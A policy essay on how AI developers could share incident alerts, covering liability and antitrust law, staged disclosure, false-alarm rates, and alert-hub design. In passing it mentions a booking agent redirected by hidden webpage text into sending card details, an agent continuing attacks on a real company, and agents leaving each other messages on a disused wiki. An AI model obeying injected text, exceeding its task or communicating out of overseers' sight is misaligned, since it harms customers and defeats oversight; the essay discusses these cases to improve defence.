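A company's lawyers are likely to ask first whether an alert could be used against the company in court. SAFE, the exchange that the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed in August, has no formal safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects companies from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. Axios reports that the alliance is counting on cybersecurity's existing culture of sharing to bring companies in. But in the United States, that sharing has had legal protection for most of the past decade.

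The protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss any case against a private company for sharing or receiving a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" in accordance with the act. An indicator is, roughly, information needed to identify an attack, a security vulnerability or a way past a security control. A defensive measure detects or blocks the threat.

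In the invented case of the booking agent, the hidden text and the address that received the card details would very likely count as indicators. The travel company would have to remove the customer's personal details before sending the indicators. A warning that agents are leaving each other messages on a disused wiki fits the definition less easily.

The act protects a developer from lawsuits over sharing an alert, but not over the incident itself. If OpenAI had sent other developers an indicator from the July breach, nobody could have sued it for sending that message, but Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in and tried to use the message as evidence. The act also doesn't require developers to share alerts, or to warn anyone else after receiving one.

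*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the law has lapsed and returned several times since its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and that it will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill includes one. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only with new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. A lawyer asked to approve an alert may therefore have to check whether the law is in force.

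Congress could renew the act, state that it covers AI incidents, and stop courts from treating an alert as an admission of fault. It could not sensibly go much further, because if an alert also protected its sender from claims over the incident, a developer could escape responsibility for serious damage by sending a short message. Developers probably fear those claims most, so even a good safe harbour would leave them with much of their reason not to send an alert.

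### Competition law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices or agreeing to limit what they sell. Exchanging sensitive business information can also break the law, even without such an agreement, if it weakens competition. An alert that only describes a flaw carries little legal risk, but the risk grows if the sender adds that it has postponed a release, and grows further if the recipients agree to postpone theirs.

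Companies seem especially careful about unreleased models. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already released, and the International Center for Law & Economics reports a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased ones. This caution could hold back alerts about incidents like the Hugging Face breach, in which one of the two OpenAI models was unreleased.

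US regulators have also left a gap in their guidance. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" where they would normally not intervene. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and began asking for views on new ones in February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, a law firm's summary.

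Developers may overestimate the legal risk. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a practising lawyer, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. The 2015 act also exempts the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law while it remains in force. An article in Lawfare proposes modelling an AI safety exemption on that one, or having the two agencies issue new guidance.

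In August, Schnabel and Crane (2026) wrote in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that a bill proposed in Congress would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. This is probably the bill that Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, attributes to Senators Banks and Schiff and describes as a narrow exemption for AI companies that share threat information.

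The bill's supporters have to distinguish it from a much larger request. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down development together, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also asked its contributors about slowing or coordinating releases.

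The recipients of an alert learn what to check and then decide separately what to do, so there is no agreement for a regulator to object to. But a politician who distrusts a broader request to let developers coordinate may well vote against a request to let them share alerts.

Even without action from Congress, developers' antitrust lawyers could approve a fixed alert form in advance, with no field for prices, customers or release plans. Engineers could then use it without a fresh legal review each time. The Forum has already built legal safeguards for its own members' exchanges. But a form doesn't control the phone calls that follow an alert, when people are most likely to start discussing what each company plans to do next.

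### Trade secrets and legal reports

Even a short alert might reveal that a company has an unreleased model, that the model is unusually good at hacking, or which contractor tests it. A competitor can promise not to use that information, as members of the Forum do, but its staff can't forget what they have read.

The sender can reduce the loss by describing what the model did and leaving out how it was trained. "Our agent kept attacking after it recognised a real company" is enough for a recipient to start a search. A neutral hub could also remove the sender's name, as confidential reporting schemes in aviation do. This works less well for AI, because a model name such as Claude or Gemini identifies the developer. Removing the model's name as well would protect the sender, but deployers could then no longer tell at once whether they were affected.

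The Forum worries that a voluntary alert could lead to a legal report. This worry is partly mistaken, because a developer has to report a critical safety incident to New York or California whether or not it sends an alert. Withholding the alert only makes it harder to prove when the developer learned of the incident.

Lawmakers could remove some of the worry by stating that an alert is not, by itself, evidence that an event met the legal definition. They could also accept the alert as the first official notice, so the sender would write only one document. But lawyers would then treat every alert as a legal filing and check each word, which would use up the few hours in which the alert is useful.

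### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

Withholding details sometimes protects the public. If OpenAI had sent every developer a full description of the flaw in Artifactory before its maker, JFrog, had a fix, the description could have helped attackers break into any company that used the product.

The risk of a leak rises with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking an alert (an invented figure), an alert sent to the Forum's five other members would have about a 5% chance of leaking. An alert sent to 120 organisations, roughly the size of the Open Secure AI Alliance, would have about a 70% chance. A channel wide enough to reach most of the companies at risk will almost certainly leak occasionally.

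The value of secrecy depends on who already knows about the flaw. A few weeks of silence may harm nobody if only the finder knows. But once attackers are using the flaw, as with the hidden text on the hotel's page, silence mainly keeps the information from the people who need to defend themselves.

Staged disclosure is a compromise between telling everyone everything and waiting for a fix. Recipients first learn only what to check, and the details follow once they are less dangerous. For the Artifactory flaw, the stages could have looked like this:

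| When | Who is told | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Within hours | Everyone on the channel | Search sealed test environments for outside connections, and close any that are open |
| The same day | JFrog | Everything needed to reproduce the flaw |
| When a fix is ready | Artifactory's customers | The flaw and the fix |
| Some weeks later | The public | How the incident happened |

The message in the top row describes a symptom without mentioning Artifactory. Defenders can look for that symptom, but attackers can do little with it. SAFE's draft timeline is also staged, but it lacks this first message. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has used a similar staged approach since 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw to a product's maker, it publishes the product's name but no technical details.

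Staging has drawbacks. A symptom can have many causes, so recipients will spend time checking harmless connections, and they have to trust the sender that the search is worth doing. Staging also works less well for some flaws, such as new jailbreaks, because a company can't search its records for a jailbreak without knowing roughly what it looks like. A trusted tester could instead try the jailbreak on each developer's models and tell the developer only whether it worked.

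A company can just as easily use secrecy as an excuse. If it has a good reason to wait, it can usually name the event it is waiting for, such as the release of a fix, and show that it has told whoever has to make the fix. Google explained its seven weeks of silence in the summer by saying that its model had done no harm, which doesn't identify anything it was waiting for.

### Employees who want to warn outsiders

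Companies notice most incidents through their staff, who may hesitate to contact outsiders if they think they could be fired for it. This became a public question in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three employees. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the breach independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed programmes on the safety team.

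OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information and broke clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach. In a public statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the specific violations.

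The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Wang says the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In their joint letter of 8 October, the three say that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also deny leaking concerns about an OpenAI model to The Information, and warn that abrupt dismissals are making other employees afraid to speak.

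Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the three shared and what the policies said. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company that holds secrets about unfixed flaws has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them. But even justified dismissals could discourage the remaining staff from sharing information. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong in talking to METR can't judge what would be safe to say to Irregular or another developer, and the cautious choice is to say nothing until a manager approves.

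A written rule would help with that. It could name the outside organisations that staff may alert, list what an alert may contain, and let the engineer on duty send one that fits the approved form. OpenAI could adopt such a rule whoever is right about the dismissals. But it would do little for an employee whose managers have decided against sending an alert. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who go to the authorities, and may well not cover a message to a competitor.

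## How often a shared alert would be false

Some of the alerts that developers sent each other would be *false alarms*, meaning that there was no incident recipients needed to act on. For example, an engineer might mistake a test for a real attack, or a monitor might flag an agent that was only doing what its user had asked. Just as burnt toast wakes everybody in a house with interlinked alarms, one company's false alarm would reach every other company on a shared channel.

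The Frontier Model Forum's May brief gives no false-alarm rate for the warnings that members exchange, but an example with invented rates can show how the errors add up.

### How linking multiplies false alarms

Suppose each developer on a channel has a probability *p* of sending a false alert in any given week. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one developer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A single developer gets through the week without a false alert with probability 1 − p. All *n* developers do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. The probability that at least one false alert arrives is therefore:

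1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, a developer sends a false alert about once every two years. With 20 such developers, the formula gives 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 1 − 0.818 = 0.182, so at least one false alert arrives in 18% of weeks. Each company would have to handle about ten false alerts a year. Without the channel, it would handle only its own, about one every two years.

How much this matters depends on the channel's *precision*, the share of its alerts that are real. Suppose a real incident happens in 2% of weeks, or about once a year, and exposes five of the 20 developers. Each of the five notices it with probability 0.3 and sends an alert if it does. All five miss it with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168, so at least one sends an alert 83% of the time. Over 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, this gives:

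- **Real alerts:** 20 weeks with an incident × 0.832 = 16.6
- **False alerts:** 980 weeks without an incident × 0.182 = 178.5
- **Precision:** 16.6 ÷ (16.6 + 178.5) = 0.085, or about 9%

All the alerts in a week count as one here, and false alerts that arrive during a real incident are left out. Recipients would check almost 11 false alerts for every real one, even though each sender makes a mistake only once in two years. Precision is this low mainly because real incidents are rare.

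### Waiting for a second sender

Recipients could agree to act only when at least two developers send an alert in the same week. The chance of two or more false alerts in a week is the chance of at least one, 0.182, minus the chance of exactly one. Any of the 20 developers could send the single false alert while the other 19 send none, so the chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ = 0.165. The difference is 0.017, so recipients would act on false alerts in 1.7% of weeks instead of 18%.

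The rule also reduces detection of real incidents from 83% to 47%. The chance that at least one of the five exposed developers notices is 0.832, and the chance that exactly one notices is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.360, so the chance that at least two notice is 0.832 − 0.360 = 0.472.

| | One sender is enough | Two senders must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alert in a week without an incident | 18% | 1.7% |
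| Chance of detecting a real incident | 83% | 47% |
| False alerts in 1,000 weeks | 178.5 | 16.5 |
| Real alerts in 1,000 weeks | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Precision | About 9% | About 36% |

Precision is four times as high under the two-sender rule. Over the 1,000 weeks, the rule prevents 162 false alerts but misses about seven additional real incidents, or one for every 22 or so false alerts prevented. The rule is worth using only if missing one incident harms recipients less than acting on about 22 false alerts.

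Household smoke alarms are designed the opposite way, accepting frequent false alarms to avoid missing a fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses them to explain why the body so often produces pain, coughing or anxiety when nothing is seriously wrong. Frequent false alarms are worth tolerating when danger is uncertain, responding does little harm and failing to respond could be catastrophic. By that reasoning, a precision of 9% could be acceptable if companies are only asked to search their logs, but probably not if they are asked to shut down their agents.

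A second sender may also take days to appear. In July 2026, a strict two-sender rule would have held back Hugging Face's warning for five days, until OpenAI published its own statement.

The rule becomes less useful as a channel grows. With 120 senders, roughly the size of the Open Secure AI Alliance, two or more would send false alerts in 34% of weeks. Many of those alerts would be unrelated, so the rule should count two alerts as agreeing only if they describe the same kind of event.

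### When monitors fail together

These figures all assume that developers make mistakes independently. In practice, several might install the same faulty update to the same monitoring software, rely on the same contractor, or read the same mistaken news report. A developer might also appear to confirm an alert when it has only read the first one and repeated it.

Suppose that in 2% of weeks a shared fault causes several developers to send the same false alert, in addition to the mistakes they make separately. If one sender is enough, the chance of a false alert in a week without an incident rises only from 18% to 20%. If two must agree, it more than doubles, from 1.7% to 3.7% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.017), and precision falls from 36% to 21%. The two-sender rule protects recipients from separate mistakes that happen to coincide, but not from shared faults. It may make a false alert from a shared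 fault more convincing, because several companies appear to have found the same thing.

Several developers' monitors can also miss the same incident. If the five exposed developers used identical monitors that all noticed an incident or all missed it, the chance of detection would be 30% under either rule, instead of 83% or 47%. Something like this happened in Irregular's tests, where the earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months. Adding more developers whose monitors had the same blind spot would not have helped much.

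Two alerts that agree are more convincing when their evidence comes from different sources. In the Hugging Face breach, one company had found stolen credentials and the other had found a server name, and a single faulty monitor could hardly have produced both. The operators of a channel could ask senders how they know about an incident, and treat two alerts as confirmation only if the answers differ.

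### What households do about nuisance alarms

Smoke alarms have low precision too. In the 2010 poll that Ahrens reports, 63% of people whose alarm had sounded in the past year said that ordinary cooking, smoking or steam had set it off the last time, and 5% said it had alerted them to a fire. Precision was 5% if only fires count, and perhaps as high as 27% if we include the near misses that 22% of people reported. An AI channel's precision would likewise depend on whether we count near misses such as the malicious code that a maintainer refused during AISI's tests.

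Some people respond to nuisance alarms by disabling the device. Ahrens estimates that between 2012 and 2016 there were 25,700 reported US home fires a year in which an alarm should have sounded and didn't. These fires killed an average of 440 people a year. The most common reason for the failure, in 43% of cases, was a missing or disconnected battery. Ahrens says people often disconnect the power because of unwanted alarms, though some do it to stop the low-battery chirp.

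Trials that compare two kinds of sensor give better evidence of cause and effect. An ionization alarm detects smoke by its effect on a tiny electric current through the air, while a photoelectric alarm detects the light that smoke scatters. Cooking sets off ionization alarms more easily. Mueller, Sidman and colleagues (2008), in *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*, randomly assigned one type or the other to 761 low- to middle-income households in King County, Washington. After nine months, 20% of the ionization alarms no longer worked, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones, according to the University of Washington's *Not all smoke alarms created equal* (2008). Usually, somebody had removed or disconnected the battery. The gap was similar six months later.

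Households were assigned their alarms at random, so differences between the households are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Nuisance alarms are the obvious explanation, and other studies agree. *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* followed up 104 households after six months. Homes with ionization alarms had more than eight times the rate of false alarms, and people had disconnected 19% of those alarms, compared with 4% of the photoelectric ones. *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?* (2011), a randomized trial in 628 rural Iowa homes, also found that nuisance alarms were part of the reason alarms near kitchens had stopped working after 42 months.

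The trials compared sensors, so they don't show whether people disable linked alarms more often than unlinked ones. But disabling a linked alarm can do more damage, because someone who takes the battery out of an annoying kitchen alarm may also stop it from warning people in the bedrooms. Similarly, an engineer on an AI channel could send all alerts to a folder that nobody reads, and the senders would have no way of knowing.

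### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency falsely warned the public that a ballistic missile was on its way and told people to take shelter. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), written testimony to the US Senate by an official at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), explains what went wrong.

The agency was running a drill during a change of shift. The recording that started the drill contained the word "exercise" three times but also the phrase "this is not a drill". One employee believed the attack was real and sent a live alert. Nobody else made that mistake, but the agency let one person send a missile warning alone. The supervisor who should have been watching was out of the room, having misunderstood which shift would run the drill.

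The alert system worked well technically. Most broadcasters and all four national mobile carriers passed the message on within seconds. They had no discretion to question it, just as a linked smoke alarm sounds whenever another does.

The correction took much longer. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* found that the agency first announced the mistake on social media, 13 minutes after the alert. It took 38 minutes to send a correction through the phone and broadcast systems that had carried the alert. McGinnis notes that the agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert.

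McGinnis also says that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. This check is much faster than waiting for a second developer, because two people in the same office can compare what they know within a minute, and it hardly changes the chance of noticing a real incident. But the second approval doesn't help if a faulty monitor misleads both people.

*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) studied 14,530 tweets about the alert from the 38 minutes before the correction and the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people expressed fear, passed the warning on and tried to find out whether it was real. Mistrust of the authorities emerged as a theme only afterwards. Many people also complained about how long the correction had taken, so the delay, as well as the original mistake, may have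 damaged trust. Tweets from a single morning can't show whether anyone would ignore the next alert.

### Do people stop responding after repeated false warnings?

US tornado warnings are the closest thing to a long-running test. About three-quarters of them are false, so their precision is about 25%, between the two figures in the worked example. Researchers disagree about how false warnings affect the way people respond.

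*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people within a month of severe weather in their area. People were less likely to protect themselves in counties where a larger share of past warnings had been false. The estimates imply that the odds of a resident taking any protective action were about 18% lower when the county's false-alarm share was ten percentage points higher.

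But most residents seemed unaware of their county's record. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half the warnings were false. False alarms probably wouldn't make people complacent if they hadn't noticed them, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution in interpreting it.

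*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such pattern in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether its residents said they had taken protective action. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, though 44% said they would be more critical of it.

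But those surveys had little chance of detecting an effect, because there were few counties with accurate warning records for comparison. On average, 87 to 88% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Lim and colleagues also cite an analysis that found more tornado deaths and injuries in areas with more false alarms, even after accounting for the tornado's intensity and how much warning people had.

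In an experiment, researchers decide who gets the false alarms, which avoids the problem of differences between places. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) gave 2,000 people in the UK a series of climate forecasts and asked how much they would pay for protection. For nine rounds, one group received accurate forecasts and another received forecasts that warned too often. About 75% of the first group's warnings came true, and about 42% of the second group's. Both groups then received accurate forecasts in the tenth round.

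When that last forecast contained a warning, people who had seen many false alarms offered an average of 305 points out of 500, compared with 330 in the group with accurate forecasts, a real but small difference of about 8%. A third group, whose forecasts had often failed to warn them, offered 349. The probability stated in the forecast affected people's offers much more than their experience of false alarms did.

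In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, with advice from a computer. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that people followed the advice less often when the share of false recommendations was 68% instead of 64%. Telling people the probability of freezing significantly improved compliance, but lowering the rate of false recommendations slightly did not.

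Even accurate alerts can wear people out. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to measure movement after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People moved quickly towards shelter at first, but their response weakened over the following months. In the researchers' tests, neither learning that local alerts were often false nor finding closer shelter explained the decline. The response was weakest where people had recently spent the most time under alert, which suggests fatigue. The researchers estimate that a sustained response could have prevented another 8 to 15% of the civilian casualties in the later months.

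Companies' security staff may behave differently from people deciding whether to shelter from a tornado or a missile, because they handle alerts as part of their job and a false one takes time from other work. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a common problem in workplaces with safety alarms. Designers set the alarms to react to the slightest irregularity, to miss as little as possible. Most of the alarms are then false, and operators respond more slowly or less often. The evidence is mixed here too. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with unreliable collision warnings, and others in which the false-alarm rate made little difference.

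The experiments make it likely that false alarms reduce the response somewhat, but they give no reason to expect recipients to abandon a channel after a few mistakes. The effect can still be severe in some places. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how the mayor of Carnation, a small American city, drove to the evacuation site every time the alarm sounded, but after repeated false alarms nobody joined him.

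### Reducing false alarms without missing more incidents

Waiting for a second sender reduces false alarms but also misses more incidents, because it requires more evidence. Nesse notes that a detector with more information to separate danger from background noise can avoid this trade-off, producing fewer false alarms without becoming less safe.

At home, the easiest improvement is to move the alarm. Ahrens cites the US fire code, which requires most smoke alarms to be at least ten feet from cooking appliances. Better sensors also help. In 2019, Ahrens described a forthcoming product test that would require alarms to resist cooking smoke but still sound within three minutes when polyurethane foam burns. Moving or replacing the kitchen alarm reduces false alarms from the unit that causes most of them and leaves the others as sensitive as before.

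An AI channel would also have fewer false alerts if it dealt with its worst sender. If 19 developers each had a 1% weekly chance of sending a false alert and one had a 20% chance, false alerts would arrive in 34% of weeks, compared with 18% if all 20 had a 1% chance. If all 20 reduced their chance to 0.1%, false alerts would arrive in only 2% of weeks. Detection would stay at 83% and precision would rise to 46%, both higher than under the two-sender rule. A tenfold reduction would be hard to achieve, but having a colleague check each alert would at least catch mistakes like the one in Hawaii.

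Developers can improve only if they learn which of their alerts were false. Recipients could report what they found, and the channel could send each developer a private summary. A developer with a 20% weekly rate would send about ten false alerts a year and would be easy to identify. Smaller differences would be hard to distinguish from luck. A developer with a 1% weekly rate has about a 10% chance of sending two or more false alerts in a year, so if all 20 developers had that rate, about two of them would.

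Punishing developers for false alerts would be a mistake, because they already have several reasons not to send alerts. It would also reward companies for staying silent, since that is the surest way to avoid a false alert. A fair record of a developer's alerts would include the incidents it should have reported and didn't.

Severity levels could keep much of the benefit of the two-sender rule without delaying the first warning. An alert from one developer would go out immediately at a lower level, with a request that recipients check their records that day. If a second developer found independent evidence, the channel would raise the alert to the highest level. In the worked example, lower-level alerts would still detect 83% of incidents, and 36% of highest-level alerts would be real.

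Research on volcano warnings supports using alert levels. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people lose confidence fastest when they treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of higher risk. The main danger of using levels is that recipients would start ignoring the lower level, where most false alarms would be. Senders might then mark everything as urgent to get attention, which would make the levels useless.

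Stating a confidence level has the best experimental support of these remedies, because people in both the forecast and the road-salting experiments responded to probabilities. But the researchers supplied those probabilities, while an engineer who writes "70% sure" during an incident is making a personal estimate. Counting how many of the alerts marked 70% turned out to be real could test such estimates. With only about a dozen alerts a year, that would take years to show much, so a few broad categories such as "suspected" and "confirmed" would be better at first because they imply less precision.

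Prompt cancellation is easier than any of these, and Hawaii shows the harm in not preparing for it. McGinnis recommends written procedures for false alerts, with corrections sent over the same systems as the original. On an AI channel, the engineer who sent an alert should be able to withdraw it without asking a manager, if the channel can confirm that the withdrawal is genuine. The message should also explain the mistake, since openness from warning agencies can reduce scepticism, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023). Recipients who forwarded the alert to contractors or customers would need to forward the withdrawal too, or those companies might keep searching for a nonexistent problem.

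## How alerts travel and what happens when one part fails

If a wire between two interlinked smoke alarms breaks, each alarm still works on its own, so the household may not learn of the fault until somebody presses a test button and notices that the other alarms don't sound. A channel for AI alerts could also fail unnoticed, because it might go weeks without carrying an alert.

### Faults in a household link

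Many simple sets of alarms don't monitor the wiring that links them, according to the British Standards Institution's *Fire detection and fire alarm systems for buildings* (2013), a code of practice for homes. Where a system has central control equipment, the code calls for a warning within 100 seconds of a break or short circuit. It doesn't call for such monitoring in ordinary linked alarms.

Some wiring mistakes are worse than a break in the link. Connecting the live mains wire to the terminal meant for the link can permanently damage the whole set, which may leave the house with no working alarms.

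Mixing brands can also stop the link from working. Kidde tests its smoke alarms only with the compatible models listed in each user guide, and warns that signals between different brands may not transmit or synchronise as designed. Kidde has a commercial reason to discourage mixed sets, but the warning is plausible because manufacturers don't all use the same signal.

If alarms share a power supply, its failure can disable them all at once. According to the British code, every source of power fails at some time, and a set that runs only on the mains then stops working however many alarms it has. People may light candles during a power cut, so the house can lose its alarms just when a fire becomes more likely.

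A backup battery in each alarm protects against failure of the shared power supply. Some radio-linked sets don't use a shared supply. The alarms described in Kidde's *Intelligent Wire-free Smoke Alarm User Guide* run on sealed ten-year batteries and form their own radio network.

US rules go further for household systems that report to a monitoring centre. A committee record from the NFPA (2022) quotes rules that require testing the connection at least once a month, 24 hours of backup power for much of the equipment, and notice of a failed connection within seven days. An employee of Ring, a home security company, proposed daily tests and notice within 24 hours. The committee rejected the proposal because it included no evidence that monthly tests were inadequate.

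Testing a link more often greatly shortens the time a silent failure goes unnoticed. Suppose a link breaks once a year at a random moment, and somebody repairs it as soon as a test reveals the fault. With monthly tests, the fault lasts about 15 days on average, so the link works 96% of the time. With daily tests, it lasts about half a day, and the link works 99.9% of the time. Software could send a daily test message to every member of an AI channel at almost no expense, and notify an engineer when a member's system didn't reply.

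### Direct links, a hub, or a hub with backups

AI companies could link directly to one another, as simple alarms do, with no central equipment. Each of *n* organisations would need a link to each of the other *n* − 1. Every link is shared by two organisations, so the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement would need 15 links, and the 120 or so organisations in the Open Secure AI Alliance would need about 7,140.

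Each link between two organisations needs a contact on both sides who answers at night and a way to check that a message is genuine. Six companies could maintain these links, but in a group of 120, each organisation would have 119 contacts to keep up to date. If one contact in ten was wrong, an alert would miss about 12 organisations, and the sender's engineers would have to contact them separately during the incident.

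With a hub, each organisation needs only one link, but the hub becomes a *single point of failure*, a part whose failure alone stops the whole system. A second hub or a telephone list can serve as a backup.

| | Direct links | One hub | Two hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links for 6 organisations | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Links for 120 organisations | 7,140 | 120 | 240 |
| If one link fails | Two organisations lose touch with each other | One organisation gets no alerts | That organisation uses its other link |
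| If a hub fails | Does not apply | Nobody gets alerts | Alerts go through the other hub |
| Hiding the sender's name | Difficult | The hub can remove it | Either hub can remove it |

A telephone list is slower but needs very little equipment. If the sender calls three organisations and each organisation then calls three more, four rounds of calls reach 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 others. At half an hour a round, that takes two hours. But if one of the first three doesn't answer, about 40 organisations hear nothing. Putting each organisation on two callers' lists would greatly reduce that risk but double the number of calls to about 240.

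### How much a second hub helps

A hub that works 99% of the time is down for 3.65 days a year. If a second hub is equally reliable and fails independently of the first, both are down at the same time for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the year, or about 53 minutes.

In practice, two hubs may use the same cloud provider, login service or software. Suppose a tenth of each hub's downtime has a shared cause that takes down both:

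- **Shared outages:** 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the year
- **Separate outages that coincide:** 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the year
- **Total:** 0.001081 of the year, or about nine and a half hours

The shared outages account for all but 43 minutes of that. Adding a third hub vulnerable to the same cause would therefore prevent less than an hour of downtime a year, while removing the cause would prevent almost nine hours.

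Many US local governments lost two routes for emergency warnings in November 2025, after a cyberattack on the vendor of CodeRED, a commercial service they used to warn residents. Beltrami County's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025) reports that the Minnesota county lost access to CodeRED on 10 November. Authorities that used CodeRED then lost access to IPAWS, the federal system that carries warnings to mobile phones and broadcasters. The county still had its website and the Facebook pages of its sheriff and emergency managers, but those mainly reach people who are already looking for information.

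The City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) describes cutting off IPAWS, the federal system, as a precaution. That may well have been sensible, since an intruder in CodeRED might have been able to send false warnings across the country. But a county that had treated IPAWS as its backup found that both routes depended on the same vendor's security. An AI channel's backup should therefore use a different vendor and different logins, and each member should keep a copy of the telephone list offline.

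The figures also hold only if outages are unrelated to incidents. If a hub was down 1% of the time at random, and one real incident happened a year, an outage would block a real alert about once a century. But an attacker who planned to use the same trick on several companies could take the hub down first, so members should treat an unexplained outage as a reason to check their own systems.

### Slow review and control by one member

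A hub can be online and still fail to deliver an alert in time. Its staff may want to read each alert before passing it on, to catch mistakes or remove the sender's name. If they work from nine to five on weekdays, they cover 40 of the week's 168 hours. An alert that arrives at a random time then waits about 15 hours on average before anyone opens it, and one sent on a Friday evening waits until Monday.

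If Anthropic had sent an alert about Claude Mythos 5 through such a hub on the evening of Friday 24 July 2026, the alert would have reached AISI after two days of tests on that model. The federal reporting process that Hoefer describes would also need weekend staff to avoid such a delay.

A hub can avoid most of the delay by forwarding any alert from a verified member at once and reviewing it afterwards. More false alarms would get through, so this works best where a colleague of the sender has already checked the alert. A sender that wanted to stay anonymous would also have to leave its own name out of the text.

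One member could also gain control of the hub, perhaps by paying for most of it or supplying its staff. That member could delay alerts about its own models or read competitors' alerts before anyone else. If SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, also handled alerts, its other members would want a way to tell whether it was withholding any.

Numbering the alerts would help members notice missing ones. The hub would give each alert the next number in a sequence and send the sender a receipt. If members received alerts 41 and 43, they would know to ask about 42. A dishonest hub could still send different lists to different members, so members would have to compare their lists now and then. A sender that suspects the hub can also use backup contacts instead.

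### What a thief could take from a hub

The attack on CodeRED stopped warnings and also exposed residents' data. In North Dakota, Morton County (2025) told residents that the stolen data might include their names, addresses, telephone numbers and CodeRED passwords. A criminal group called INC Ransom claimed responsibility. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* reports that the group published screenshots that appeared to show passwords in readable form.

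A hub for AI alerts could hold more dangerous material than a smoke alarm hub. Its old messages might describe unfixed flaws, and its member records might show which companies ran the affected models. Together these would give an attacker a method and a list of targets.

The safeguard is for the hub to store as little as possible. A sender can encrypt an alert so that only the recipients can read it, and the hub can delete its copy once they confirm receipt. But a hub that can't read alerts can't review them or look for patterns across them. One compromise is to send the symptoms through the hub in readable form and the technical details directly to the few organisations that need them.

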